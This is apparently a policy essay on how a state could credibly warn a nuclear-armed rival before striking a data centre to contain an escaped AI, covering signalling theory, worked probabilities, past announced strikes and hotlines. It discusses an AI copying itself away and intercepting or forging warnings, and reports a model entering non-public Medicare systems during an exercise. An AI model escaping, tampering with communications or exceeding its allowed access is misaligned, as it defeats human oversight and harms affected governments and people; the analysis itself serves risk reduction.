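Before bombing a data centre, a state could send its rival a short message saying that an AI system has escaped and is running in the building, and that the strike will destroy nothing else. If the rival believed it, much of the danger would pass. But a government planning a first strike would have good reason to send the same message, because a rival that believed it might wait another ten minutes to launch its missiles, which could be all the time the attacker needed.

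Game theorists call such a warning cheap talk, meaning that a false one is as easy to send as a true one. Cheap talk can still be useful. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can trust each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. Nuclear-armed states don't want an accidental war either, so they often have reason to believe each other. But a warning is harder to believe when some senders would gain from lying. Here, the sender the observing state fears most, one disguising a first strike as an AI-containment strike, also has the most to gain from a lie.

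### What makes a signal costly

Most of the theory on this subject grew out of the opposite problem of how a state can convince others that it will fight. Schelling argued in the 1950s that a government can tie its own hands, so that backing out later would be impossible or very damaging, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis considered the receiver's side and distinguished signals, which a liar can send as easily as an honest state, from indices, which the receiver thinks the sender could not easily fake. A promise to leave a rival's radars alone is a signal in this sense, while radars that still work ten minutes after the explosion are closer to an index.

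Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorted costly signals into two types. Leaders can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that they will suffer at home if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. An acting state would need signalling to convince its rival that an AI really did escape, and commitment to convince it that no more missiles will follow.

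High cost alone doesn't make a warning credible, though. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next but also makes victory more likely if war comes, so a state can sometimes bluff with it. An acting state that sent its bombers into the air to show how seriously it took the AI would also be getting ready for war, so its rival would learn very little from the expense.

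A signal separates honest states from attackers only if an attacker would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being believed. In a trade dispute, a loss of a few billion dollars might be enough. In a nuclear first strike, the attacker hopes to disarm its main enemy, and a few billion dollars is small compared with that gain. The most convincing signals are therefore probably those that would make a first strike more likely to fail.

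### Signals open to the acting state

To make its warning more credible, the acting state could strike its own facilities first. If the AI was running in both countries, the state would have reason to do this anyway, and it would lose some of its best computers just when it might need them. But a rival can't tell from satellite images whether a burning building held the country's most advanced chips or old ones due for replacement. Switching machines off would be an even smaller sacrifice, because the owner could switch them on again within hours. An attacker that expected to win a nuclear war might also be willing to sacrifice a few data centres that did hold advanced chips.

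Research on signalling gives some support to a temporary shutdown, however. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types to Fearon's: instalment costs, which the sender goes on paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can partly recover. In Quek's experiments all four types could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. An acting state might suspend all its large AI projects, for example, until the rival had checked its claim. An honest government could expect to reopen them. (Experimental subjects are not generals with missiles in the air, so this is only suggestive.)

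Keeping nuclear forces off alert would be more informative, because a state about to launch a first strike would want its submarines at sea, its bombers loaded and its leaders in shelters. It would also be harder for the acting state to accept, since its generals would want the bombers ready in case the rival misread the containment strike. The signal is also technically limited because the United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes even in peacetime, so their silos would look much the same before a first strike as on any other day.

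A state could make its warning more credible by inviting observers from the rival state. Officers might sit in the operations room during the strike, or engineers might examine the escaped AI. Either group would see things the host normally guards closely, which a state planning a surprise attack could hardly allow. But observers need visas, flights and interpreters, so unless they were already in place, they would arrive after the rival had decided how to respond.

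Sparing the rival's command systems is the fastest signal, and the rival can check it without trusting anyone. Its officers know within minutes whether their radars, satellites and links to the missile crews are working. An attacker that left these alone would give up much of what makes a first strike worth attempting. The attacker could still hit them in a second wave, so the signal becomes more reassuring as the minutes pass without another attack.

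The AI might survive in the systems that the acting state has promised not to touch. Vermeer supposes that an AI dangerous enough to justify extreme measures might be highly integrated with key systems. If some of those belonged to a rival's military, a containment strike probably could not both reassure the rival and reach every system the AI was using. The acting state would also have to know which systems to avoid, and the rival might be worried to learn how much it knew.

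### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much each piece of evidence might change the observing state's judgment. Suppose the state considers only two explanations, a first strike and a containment strike, and starts out thinking a first strike is four times as likely, which gives it a probability of 80%. A government that has just learned of an attack by a nuclear-armed rival might well be that pessimistic.

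The officers then consider how likely they would be to see each piece of evidence under either explanation. A first strike would rarely open with a single conventional hit far from any nuclear forces, because that would waste the surprise, so the example gives this a likelihood of 0.05. Under containment it gets 0.6. To update the odds, the officers multiply them by the first figure divided by the second:

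4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.6) = 0.33

Odds of 0.33 to 1 mean a 25% probability of a first strike. The state that struck then sends a message saying that it meant to stop an AI. An honest state would nearly always send one (0.9), but an attacker might easily do so too (0.5), so the probability only falls to 16%. Finally, engineers from both states examine evidence of the escape together and agree that it is genuine. An attacker could rarely arrange this (0.02), while an honest state could do so more often than not (0.6), so the probability drops to 0.6%.

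If the attack is a HEMP burst instead of a conventional hit, the odds that it is a first strike rather than containment rise to 24 to 1. Planners have long expected that a nuclear war might open with such a burst (probability 0.3), while few attempts at containment would go that far (0.05).

| Evidence | Likelihood if it is a first strike | Likelihood if it is containment | Probability of a first strike, conventional case | Probability of a first strike, HEMP case |
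|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | 80% | 80% |
| Conventional hit far from nuclear forces | 0.05 | 0.6 | 25% | |
| HEMP burst | 0.3 | 0.05 | | 96% |
| Message claiming containment | 0.5 | 0.9 | 16% | 93% |
| Jointly checked evidence | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 31% |

Multiplying the figures in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under any given explanation. That is doubtful, because an attacker clever enough to disguise the start of a first strike as an attack on a data centre would almost certainly send the matching message too. If the likelihood of a message from such an attacker were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the message would add nothing, and the conventional case would stay at 25% until the engineers had finished. The example also leaves out a deliberate attack on a competitor's AI programme, which a rival might punish even though it is not a first strike.

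### When launching looks better than waiting

Whether 93% is high enough to make a government fire depends on what it stands to lose. As before, waiting is the better choice as long as *p* × *L* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *M*, where *p* is the probability of a first strike, *M* the harm of launching by mistake and *L* the extra harm of waiting when the attack is real. Dividing both sides by *L* and by (1 − *p*) turns this into a rule about odds. Launching looks better only if

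*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *M* ÷ *L*.

The left side is the odds of a first strike, so the officers can compare it directly with the odds in the example. If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack, they should hold their fire unless the odds of a first strike are above 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

In the conventional case, the odds start at 4 and fall, so they never come near the threshold of 10. In the HEMP case, they jump to 24, and the message lowers them only to about 13, which is still above the threshold. Jointly checked evidence would bring them below 1, but engineers need days to check it and missiles take half an hour. Within that half hour, launching would still look better to the rival, even if the acting state that used HEMP explained itself promptly and honestly.

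The choice of weapon affects this result most. Using a HEMP burst instead of a conventional strike multiplies the odds that the strike is a first strike by 72, while the message divides them by 1.8. Jointly checked evidence divides them by 30, so it is by far the best way to correct a false impression, provided it arrives in time and nobody can fake it. If an attacker could produce convincing fake evidence one time in five instead of one time in fifty, the last figure in the HEMP case would be 82% rather than 31%.

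The result also depends on the officers' starting estimate. If they had started at 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the message would have brought the odds in the HEMP case down to exactly 10, the point at which launching and waiting look equally bad. Because such a small change in the starting estimate can make a large difference to the outcome, it means little whether the example falls just above or just below the threshold.

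The ratio of *M* to *L* is the input that the observing state controls, since it can make its weapons harder to destroy. At a ratio of 100, the threshold would be 99%, and even the unexplained HEMP burst would fall short of it. The message changes the decision only if the ratio is between about 13 and 24. Below that range the observing state would fire despite the message, and above it the state would have waited without one. No government would decide whether to launch a nuclear attack based on a table like this, but the table does suggest that the choice of weapon and target deserves more effort than the wording of the warning.

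### Three strikes announced beforehand

States do sometimes warn each other before firing missiles, and in three recent cases the public record shows roughly who told whom, and when.

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, a Syrian air base where Russian troops, perhaps as many as 100, were stationed. The strike was a response to a chemical attack that had killed more than 80 people. The Pentagon (2017) said it had notified Russian forces over the "deconfliction line", a link the two militaries used to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Officials quoted by Ferdinando (2017), in *U.S. Strike Designed to Deter Assad Regime's Use of Chemical Weapons*, said the notice was meant to avoid any misinterpretation. TIME's *The Trump Administration Warned Russia About the U.S. Missile Attack on Syria* reports that President Trump did not speak to President Putin. According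 to The New York Times' *Syria Strike Puts U.S. Relationship With Russia at Risk*, the Russians at the base had 60 to 90 minutes' notice, and the Americans did not advise them whether to take shelter or leave.

The notice seems to have achieved that. The missiles avoided the part of the base where the Russians were, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. missile strike in Syria dashes hope of improving ties with Russia* (2017), and Russia did not use its air defences. Those defences might not have helped much. *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* argues that the Russians could not have detected the launches, which took place far out at sea. If so, the warning gave them information that their own sensors could not. Russia still called the strike aggression and announced that it would suspend the line that had carried the warning.

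Russia warned the United States before it fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, but the Pentagon described it as derived from an intercontinental model, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026), so American officers had reason to be nervous about it. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges messages about missiles with its American counterpart, had automatically notified Washington 30 minutes before the launch, and that no agreement required this, as TASS reported in *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. The Pentagon confirmed a brief warning and, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*, said that the United States had not adjusted its nuclear posture.

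It is hard to say how much of that calm came from the notice. The United States had already told Ukraine and its allies to expect a possible test of such a missile, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*. The notice also didn't mean that Russia's intentions were friendly. Starchak (2024), in *Russia's Hypersonic Missile Attack on Ukraine Was an Attempt at Blackmail*, argues that the strike had limited military value and that the Kremlin meant to intimidate Europeans. Moscow could want to frighten Europe and still want Washington to know that the missile wasn't heading for the United States. When Russia fired the Oreshnik again in January 2026, during a much larger attack, analysts disagreed about whether it had given notice, according to TWZ's *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile Used in Large-Scale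 Attack on Ukraine*.

Iran gave the longest warning. On 23 June 2025, shortly after American strikes on its nuclear sites, it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. A regional source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Iran had informed Washington through two diplomatic channels hours ahead and had also told Qatar. Qatar closed its airspace. The defenders shot down 13 of the missiles and let the last one fall because it posed no threat, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025). In AP's *Trump says Iran warned US before missile strike on base in Qatar* (2025), Trump thanked Iran for the "early notice" and said that nobody had been hurt. He announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel five hours after the attack.

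All three warnings did what the sender wanted, at least on the day. But the recipients faced an easier judgement than the observing state would after a containment strike. Russia's troops were on another country's base, and the United States was not the Oreshnik's target. At Al Udeid the United States was the target, but the attacker had no nuclear weapons and fired few missiles. No nuclear-armed state has ever warned another that it was about to bomb a site on the other's territory and told it not to be alarmed.

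In early May 2026, the United States privately told Iran that it was about to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz and warned it not to interfere. According to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026), the message matched what Trump posted publicly that evening. Iran attacked American warships and commercial vessels the next day anyway. It may well have believed the warning, but it did not want to allow the operation, and even a credible warning can't remove that objection.

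Nor does one well-signalled strike establish a habit. In March 2026, less than a year after Al Udeid, Iran hit Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, and Trump insisted that even the greatest experts had not expected it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). (One of the outlet's sources described a good deal of prior warning from American intelligence about retaliation.)

### What a warning costs

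The warning about the Shayrat strike also reached the Syrians. RUSI's *US and Russia clash over Trump's strike on Syria* (2017) quotes the analyst Justin Bronk, who thought the Russians would have passed it on immediately so that the Syrian air force could move any working jets. A Syrian military source gave a similar account in an AFP report carried by Raw Story, *Syria was warned of impending attack hours before US missile strike*, but spoke of "hours" of warning and did not say who had given it. The Pentagon counted about 20 destroyed aircraft. PONARS Eurasia's *The US Airstrike in Syria and Russia* argues that these were under repair, and that by warning Russia the United States had ensured the strike would do very little to Syria's military.

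Washington could accept that, because the strike was mainly meant to deter another chemical attack. Iran could accept losing 13 of its 14 missiles for a similar reason. These limited aims also helped make the warnings believable, since a state that wanted to destroy the target would have kept quiet. A containment strike can't be just symbolic. If the AI has moved elsewhere by the time the missile arrives, the acting state has bombed its rival without containing the AI and will probably want to bomb it again.

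An AI can leave much faster than a squadron of jets. Suppose that its files come to one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, and that it has a connection carrying ten billion bits a second. Copying them somewhere else takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. A warning as long as the one before the Oreshnik launch would be enough for two copies. Telling the rival only at the moment of launch would not necessarily help, because the AI could use the missile's flight time as well. A faster strike would leave the AI less time, but it would leave the rival's leaders less time too.

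The extra time would help the rival a lot. In the earlier illustration, a government facing a 30-minute missile flight had 21 minutes to confirm the warning and decide. Half an hour's notice before launch would raise that to 51 minutes. The acting state has to weigh a smaller chance of nuclear war against a smaller chance of stopping the AI. Suppose a warning cuts the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch from 3% to 1%, but also cuts the chance of stopping the AI from 70% to 50%. The first falls by 2 percentage points and the second by 20, so the warning is worth sending only if a nuclear war would be more than ten times as bad as failing to stop the AI.

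A government that thought the AI might kill everyone would not accept that bargain. The states most sincerely frightened of a rogue AI therefore have the strongest reason to strike without warning, just as an attacker might. This casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that 90% of honest states would send a message. If only half of them would, the message would be equally likely under both explanations and would not help the rival distinguish between them.

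The acting state has some intermediate choices. It could describe the kind of strike it was planning but not name the building until the missile was close. It could tell the rival's leaders in person and ask them to keep the news from the engineers at the site, although Shayrat suggests that such news spreads. Or it could first ask the rival to disconnect the building from outside networks, which would make the later warning much safer to give. A rival willing to do that might also be willing to switch the machines off, which would make the strike unnecessary.

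The AI might interfere with the warning as well as learn of it. If the acting state had already shut down the internet, it would have to send the warning another way. An AI inside whatever network carried the warning could read it and start copying itself, or could block the message.

A missing message would raise a rival's fear of a first strike more than a delivered one would lower it. In the worked example, an honest state fails to send a message one time in ten and an attacker fails to send one half the time, so silence multiplies the odds of a first strike by five. After a conventional hit, silence would raise the probability from 25% to about 63%, whereas a message would lower it to 16%. A state that had sent a truthful warning and assumed it had arrived would not know that its rival was now much more frightened. Iran's use of two channels is a sensible precaution against this. If each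 channel had a 10% chance of failing, and they failed independently, both would fail only 1% of the time. However, an AI that had got into one government network might well be in several, so independence is questionable here too.

Forgery is worse in one respect, because a rival that knew messages could be forged would trust even genuine ones less. An AI might send a false warning to cover an attack of its own, or follow a real warning with a denial that appeared to come from the same ministry. Governments already have trouble with a milder form of this problem. In May 2026 American negotiators knew who the Iranians across the table were, but could not tell whether they spoke for the Revolutionary Guard Corps. Officials therefore bypassed those Iranians and reached the Guard's leaders through the president of Iraq's Kurdish region, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

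The warning that would have been hardest for a rogue AI to intercept or forge came about almost by accident. On the evening of the Shayrat strike, Trump was having dinner in Florida with Xi Jinping, the leader of a nuclear-armed state, and told him about the strike in person as the meal was ending.

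## Sending the message: what hotlines have and have not done

Leaders can seldom warn each other about a strike in person, so governments keep hotlines, which are standing, direct links for use in a crisis. Washington has had one with Moscow since 1963 and one with Beijing since 1998, and in September 2026 it agreed with Beijing to set up another for AI incidents. A reliable hotline helps ensure that a warning arrives, but it can't make a doubtful warning believable.

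### How a hotline works

The hotline between Washington and Moscow carries text rather than speech. A leader speaking through an interpreter can easily say something careless, or seem to, while a written message gives both sides the same words to study. Text also arrives even if no one at the other end wants to take a call, which would have mattered a good deal with China.

The American terminal is in the Pentagon's main command centre, where military translators work around the clock. Each government writes in its own language, and the receiver translates the message. A mistranslation can still cause trouble, but the receiver can't suspect the sender of planting it. The translators can phone the White House with the gist of an urgent message while they prepare an exact translation.

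To show that messages were genuine, the two governments originally relied on paper tapes of random characters, which each side made and delivered through its embassy. The machines scrambled each message with a stretch of tape that was used only once, and only the matching tape at the other end could unscramble it. Anyone without the tape would have had great trouble reading or forging a message. This would be a fairly good defence against a rogue AI, which can't get at a paper tape in a locked room. Software can now imitate a familiar voice on the telephone, so a voice is much weaker proof that a message is genuine.

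The operators test the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. They have sent passages from Shakespeare, Chekhov and a first-aid manual, and they avoid anything the other side might take for a hint. On average, the last test at any given moment was half an hour ago, which is about as long as a missile's flight. A good test record therefore shows that the line usually works, but it can't confirm that the line is working during an attack.

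The message then has to cross the receiving capital. The 1963 agreement requires each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader but leaves the arrangements to that government, so somebody may have to decide at four in the morning whether a strange message justifies waking the president. Suppose an explanation goes out just as the rival's officers finish raising the alarm, when, in the earlier illustration, 21 minutes remain for a decision. Allow one minute for transmission, five for translation, five to reach the leader and five for advisers to argue about whether the message is genuine. That leaves

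21 − 1 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 5 minutes.

The leader could send back a question in that time but would probably have to decide before the answer came.

### Washington and Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis made the need for a direct link obvious. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a letter of nearly 3,000 words that hinted at a way out. His officials handed it to the American embassy in Moscow, whose staff translated it, encoded it and sent it in sections. The last section reached Washington more than eleven hours later. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed two days later to withdraw the missiles, he had Radio Moscow broadcast his reply because that was quicker.

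The two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and opened the link that August. A telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. The machines printed about 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter would have taken

3,000 ÷ 66 ≈ 45 minutes.

This was much shorter than eleven hours but still longer than a missile's flight. A 60-word warning would have taken less than a minute, so an acting state that wants to explain itself has good reason to write a short message beforehand.

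The leaders first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled that an officer telephoned to say the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to talk to the president, and asked what to tell him. McNamara had not known that the line ended in the Pentagon, and he had to have it extended to the White House. President Lyndon Johnson sent his first reply about an hour after Kosygin's message arrived. The American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin, and accordingly addressed Johnson's message to "Comrade Kosygin", which made the Russians wonder whether Johnson was joking.

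The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. One, sent on 8 June, is probably the closest recorded precedent for a message about a containment strike. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson was sending carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean were likely to see the aircraft and might think they were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and that their only purpose was to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

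Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel halted its advance into Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast and this time did not explain the movement, because he wanted the Soviets to notice it and worry. A ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline let Johnson choose which of two similar naval movements would look harmless, though it did not end the war. The first explanation was easy to accept because the aircraft were flying to an American ship and Soviet observers could watch them turn back. Russia would have no such evidence about an American missile flying toward one of its data centres, because the missile would not turn back.

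In October 1973, during the next Arab–Israeli war, Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon used the hotline to argue about violations of a ceasefire. The most dangerous message of that crisis came by telephone on the night of 24 October, when Dobrynin read Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, a letter in which Brezhnev said he might act alone in the Middle East. Nixon was asleep, and his chief of staff decided not to wake him. Kissinger and a few other officials put American forces on alert worldwide, and they held back the reply in Nixon's name until Moscow had had time to notice the alert. They could have used the hotline to explain it at once, but they wanted it to frighten Moscow.

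A quick exchange does not bring agreement about facts either. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter concluded that Brezhnev was lying, and the troops stayed for nine years.

The two governments agreed to upgrade the hotline with satellite links in 1971, a fax service in 1984 and a computer network in 2008, which lets the operators chat while they exchange formal messages by something like email. In one respect, the computer network may be worse than a teletype for an AI emergency, because a capable AI could exploit it in more ways.

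A less famous 2013 arrangement resembles the new AI channel more closely. Washington and Moscow agreed to handle cyber incidents at three levels. Their technical teams would exchange data about malicious software, the nuclear risk reduction centres would pass formal questions, and a telephone line would connect senior security officials at the White House and the Kremlin. In October 2016 the White House used the risk reduction centres to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The reply was reportedly noncommittal. That is roughly what one would expect when the sender accuses the receiver of a deliberate act, since a working connection does not make the accusation easier to resolve.

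Routine channels may be more likely than prestigious ones to keep working when relations are bad. On 20 November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the special line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. The next day Russia's risk reduction centre still sent its automatic notice of the Oreshnik launch, because this did not depend on the presidents agreeing to talk.

### Washington and Beijing

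China and the United States agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. Its first severe test came in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three people. Washington said its planners had used a faulty map and meant to hit another building, an explanation many Chinese people have never believed. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call until a week after the bombing.

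On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific both tried to telephone Chinese officials, but for about twelve hours hardly anyone answered. Chinese officials needed that long before they were ready to talk, even though this was a peacetime accident with no missile in the air. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

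The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008, but officials have mostly used it for calls arranged in advance. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had used force against what China called a civilian airship, and so had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

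That sequence uncomfortably resembles a containment strike. One government used force against the other's property, called at once to explain and got no answer. The target was an unmanned balloon off South Carolina. If it had been a computing centre in Guizhou, the Chinese defence minister might have been keener to hear from Washington, because much more would have been at stake. Or he might have been even less willing to talk, because discussing the attack could have looked like accepting it.

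Chinese officials and scholars distrust hotlines for several reasons. They tend to see a good connection as a result of trust, whereas Americans see it as a way to manage distrust. Chinese officers may have no authority to say anything until the top leadership has agreed on a position. Silence can also be deliberate, because answering promptly and warmly would show the Americans that their behaviour had no consequences. Another objection is that safety measures encourage risk. A hotline that makes collisions less dangerous could make American sea and air patrols near China's coast more attractive, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

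Some invented numbers show that this is a serious argument. Suppose that, without a hotline, there is a 10% chance that Washington would strike a runaway AI in China, and a 4% chance that any such strike would lead to nuclear war. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.4%. A good hotline halves the danger of each strike to 2%. But if it also makes American leaders three times as willing to strike, the total becomes

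0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6%.

The hotline would then have made nuclear war more likely, even though it worked perfectly every time. In this example, the danger rises if the hotline more than doubles the chance of a strike. It seems doubtful that a hotline would affect so grave a decision that much. Still, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably reject any wording that treats a strike on Chinese soil as a normal event that requires only a notice.

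The record includes a more encouraging example. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an imminent American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. No conflict followed, though it's impossible to know how worried Beijing really was. Milley had dealt with Li before, he called before any shot had been fired, and events could soon confirm his message that America was not about to attack. When the calls became public, Donald Trump suggested that they amounted to treason, which might make another general hesitate to call.

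### The channel for AI incidents

The newest link began as a US proposal for an AI incident alert system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept it separate from the dispute over chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington within a week.

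Their governments described the agreement in slightly different words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a new dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet by November. SI stands for superintelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI in general. The Chinese text promised the same channel and dialogue for "AI", with the next exchange in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing's announcement did not use it.

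That would hardly matter in ordinary diplomacy, but in an emergency a Chinese duty officer who read that America had suffered "a superintelligence incident" might reasonably think of a machine far more capable than any human, when the sender meant a chatbot that had broken into a server. The two sides could fix this with a short glossary, which they would need anyway because the American fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

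In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each government to be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Bessent expected to raise both model testing and human control of important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither as a subject.

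The phrase about each side's own models would matter a great deal in a containment strike. If an American model escaped and Washington bombed its own data centre, an alert would clearly fit the arrangement. If a Chinese model escaped in China and Washington decided to bomb it there, Beijing would have the duty to report the incident, and Washington would have only an attack to report.

Three questions were still open in mid-November, according to EconoTimes: who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, and what either side should do after an alert. Staffing matters because Bessent runs the Treasury, and the talks that produced the channel took place alongside trade talks. If the alerts arrive at an economic ministry, someone there will have to know whom to call in the military at night. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket reached a Russian civilian office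 but was not passed on.

The threshold is hard to set because real incidents are so varied. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records. Should Washington have alerted Beijing? If it must report every event of this kind, Chinese officers will soon treat the alerts as routine. If it reports only catastrophes, the first alert will come through a channel nobody has used, and its readers will have nothing to compare it with. (Australia, whose computers the model had entered, is not a party to the channel at all.)

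The political limits are clearer. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost America its lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An alert line that imposes few duties suits that position. On the other side, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' good mood.

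It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about AI's security risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026, title translated), and a caption beside the article still listed the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced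 a separate meeting or a result by then. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

If both governments keep to the Shenzhen understanding, a rival can at least assume that a person ordered a strike and that the explanation for it comes from that person's government. But compliance would be hard to check, and an AI that had escaped control would not be bound by the understanding.

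### Does any design cover the strike itself?

Most discussion of an AI hotline concerns the AI rather than the military response, which would frighten the rival far more. Before the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Those alerts might well cover the escape that led to a strike, but nothing in the published description covers the strike itself.

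Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out the most detailed list of demands in an article whose title translates as *What Will the China–US AI Dialogue in November Discuss?* The account wants the two governments to agree first on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The proposal is stricter than anything Washington has offered. It names escape and loss of control, and an observing state would want the resulting alerts. But the article treats these incidents as something to report and study, and does not discuss what either military might do about them.

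American specialists have identified some of the same gaps. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggested starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Chan's plan is easier to begin, but LaRoche's point is closer to the danger of a containment strike, because "how to respond" could include the response of the state that sent the notice.

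At least one published design goes further and sends reports of hostile acts that investigators attribute to a state through other channels. This separation is sensible because engineers can keep exchanging facts about a runaway program while their governments argue elsewhere about who attacked whom, and a state can ask for help without accusing anyone. But a containment strike would be both an AI incident and a hostile act by a state, so the acting state would report the escape to one office and the bombing to another. If the report of the bombing arrived first, or the two offices did not talk to each other, the rival's generals would learn of the attack without the reason for it.

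The military channels could carry both parts of the message, but they too are unfinished. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that in September the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officers from both sides discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry later said that they had also discussed how to avoid miscalculation (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.*, 2026). But a Russian article by Dmitry Tserkovny (2026), whose title translates as *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements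 inside the American administration were delaying the memorandum. The two sides do not seem to have signed it at Shenzhen.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) emphasise practice in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit that is also developing CATALINK, a crisis link for national leaders. CATALINK would carry short texts and is not specific to AI, so leaders could use it to communicate about a containment strike or anything else that might start a war.

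| Link or proposal | What it would carry | Who would receive it | Would it cover a containment strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel of September 2026 | Serious AI incidents, not yet defined | Not announced | Perhaps one against the sender's own model; doubtful for a strike abroad |
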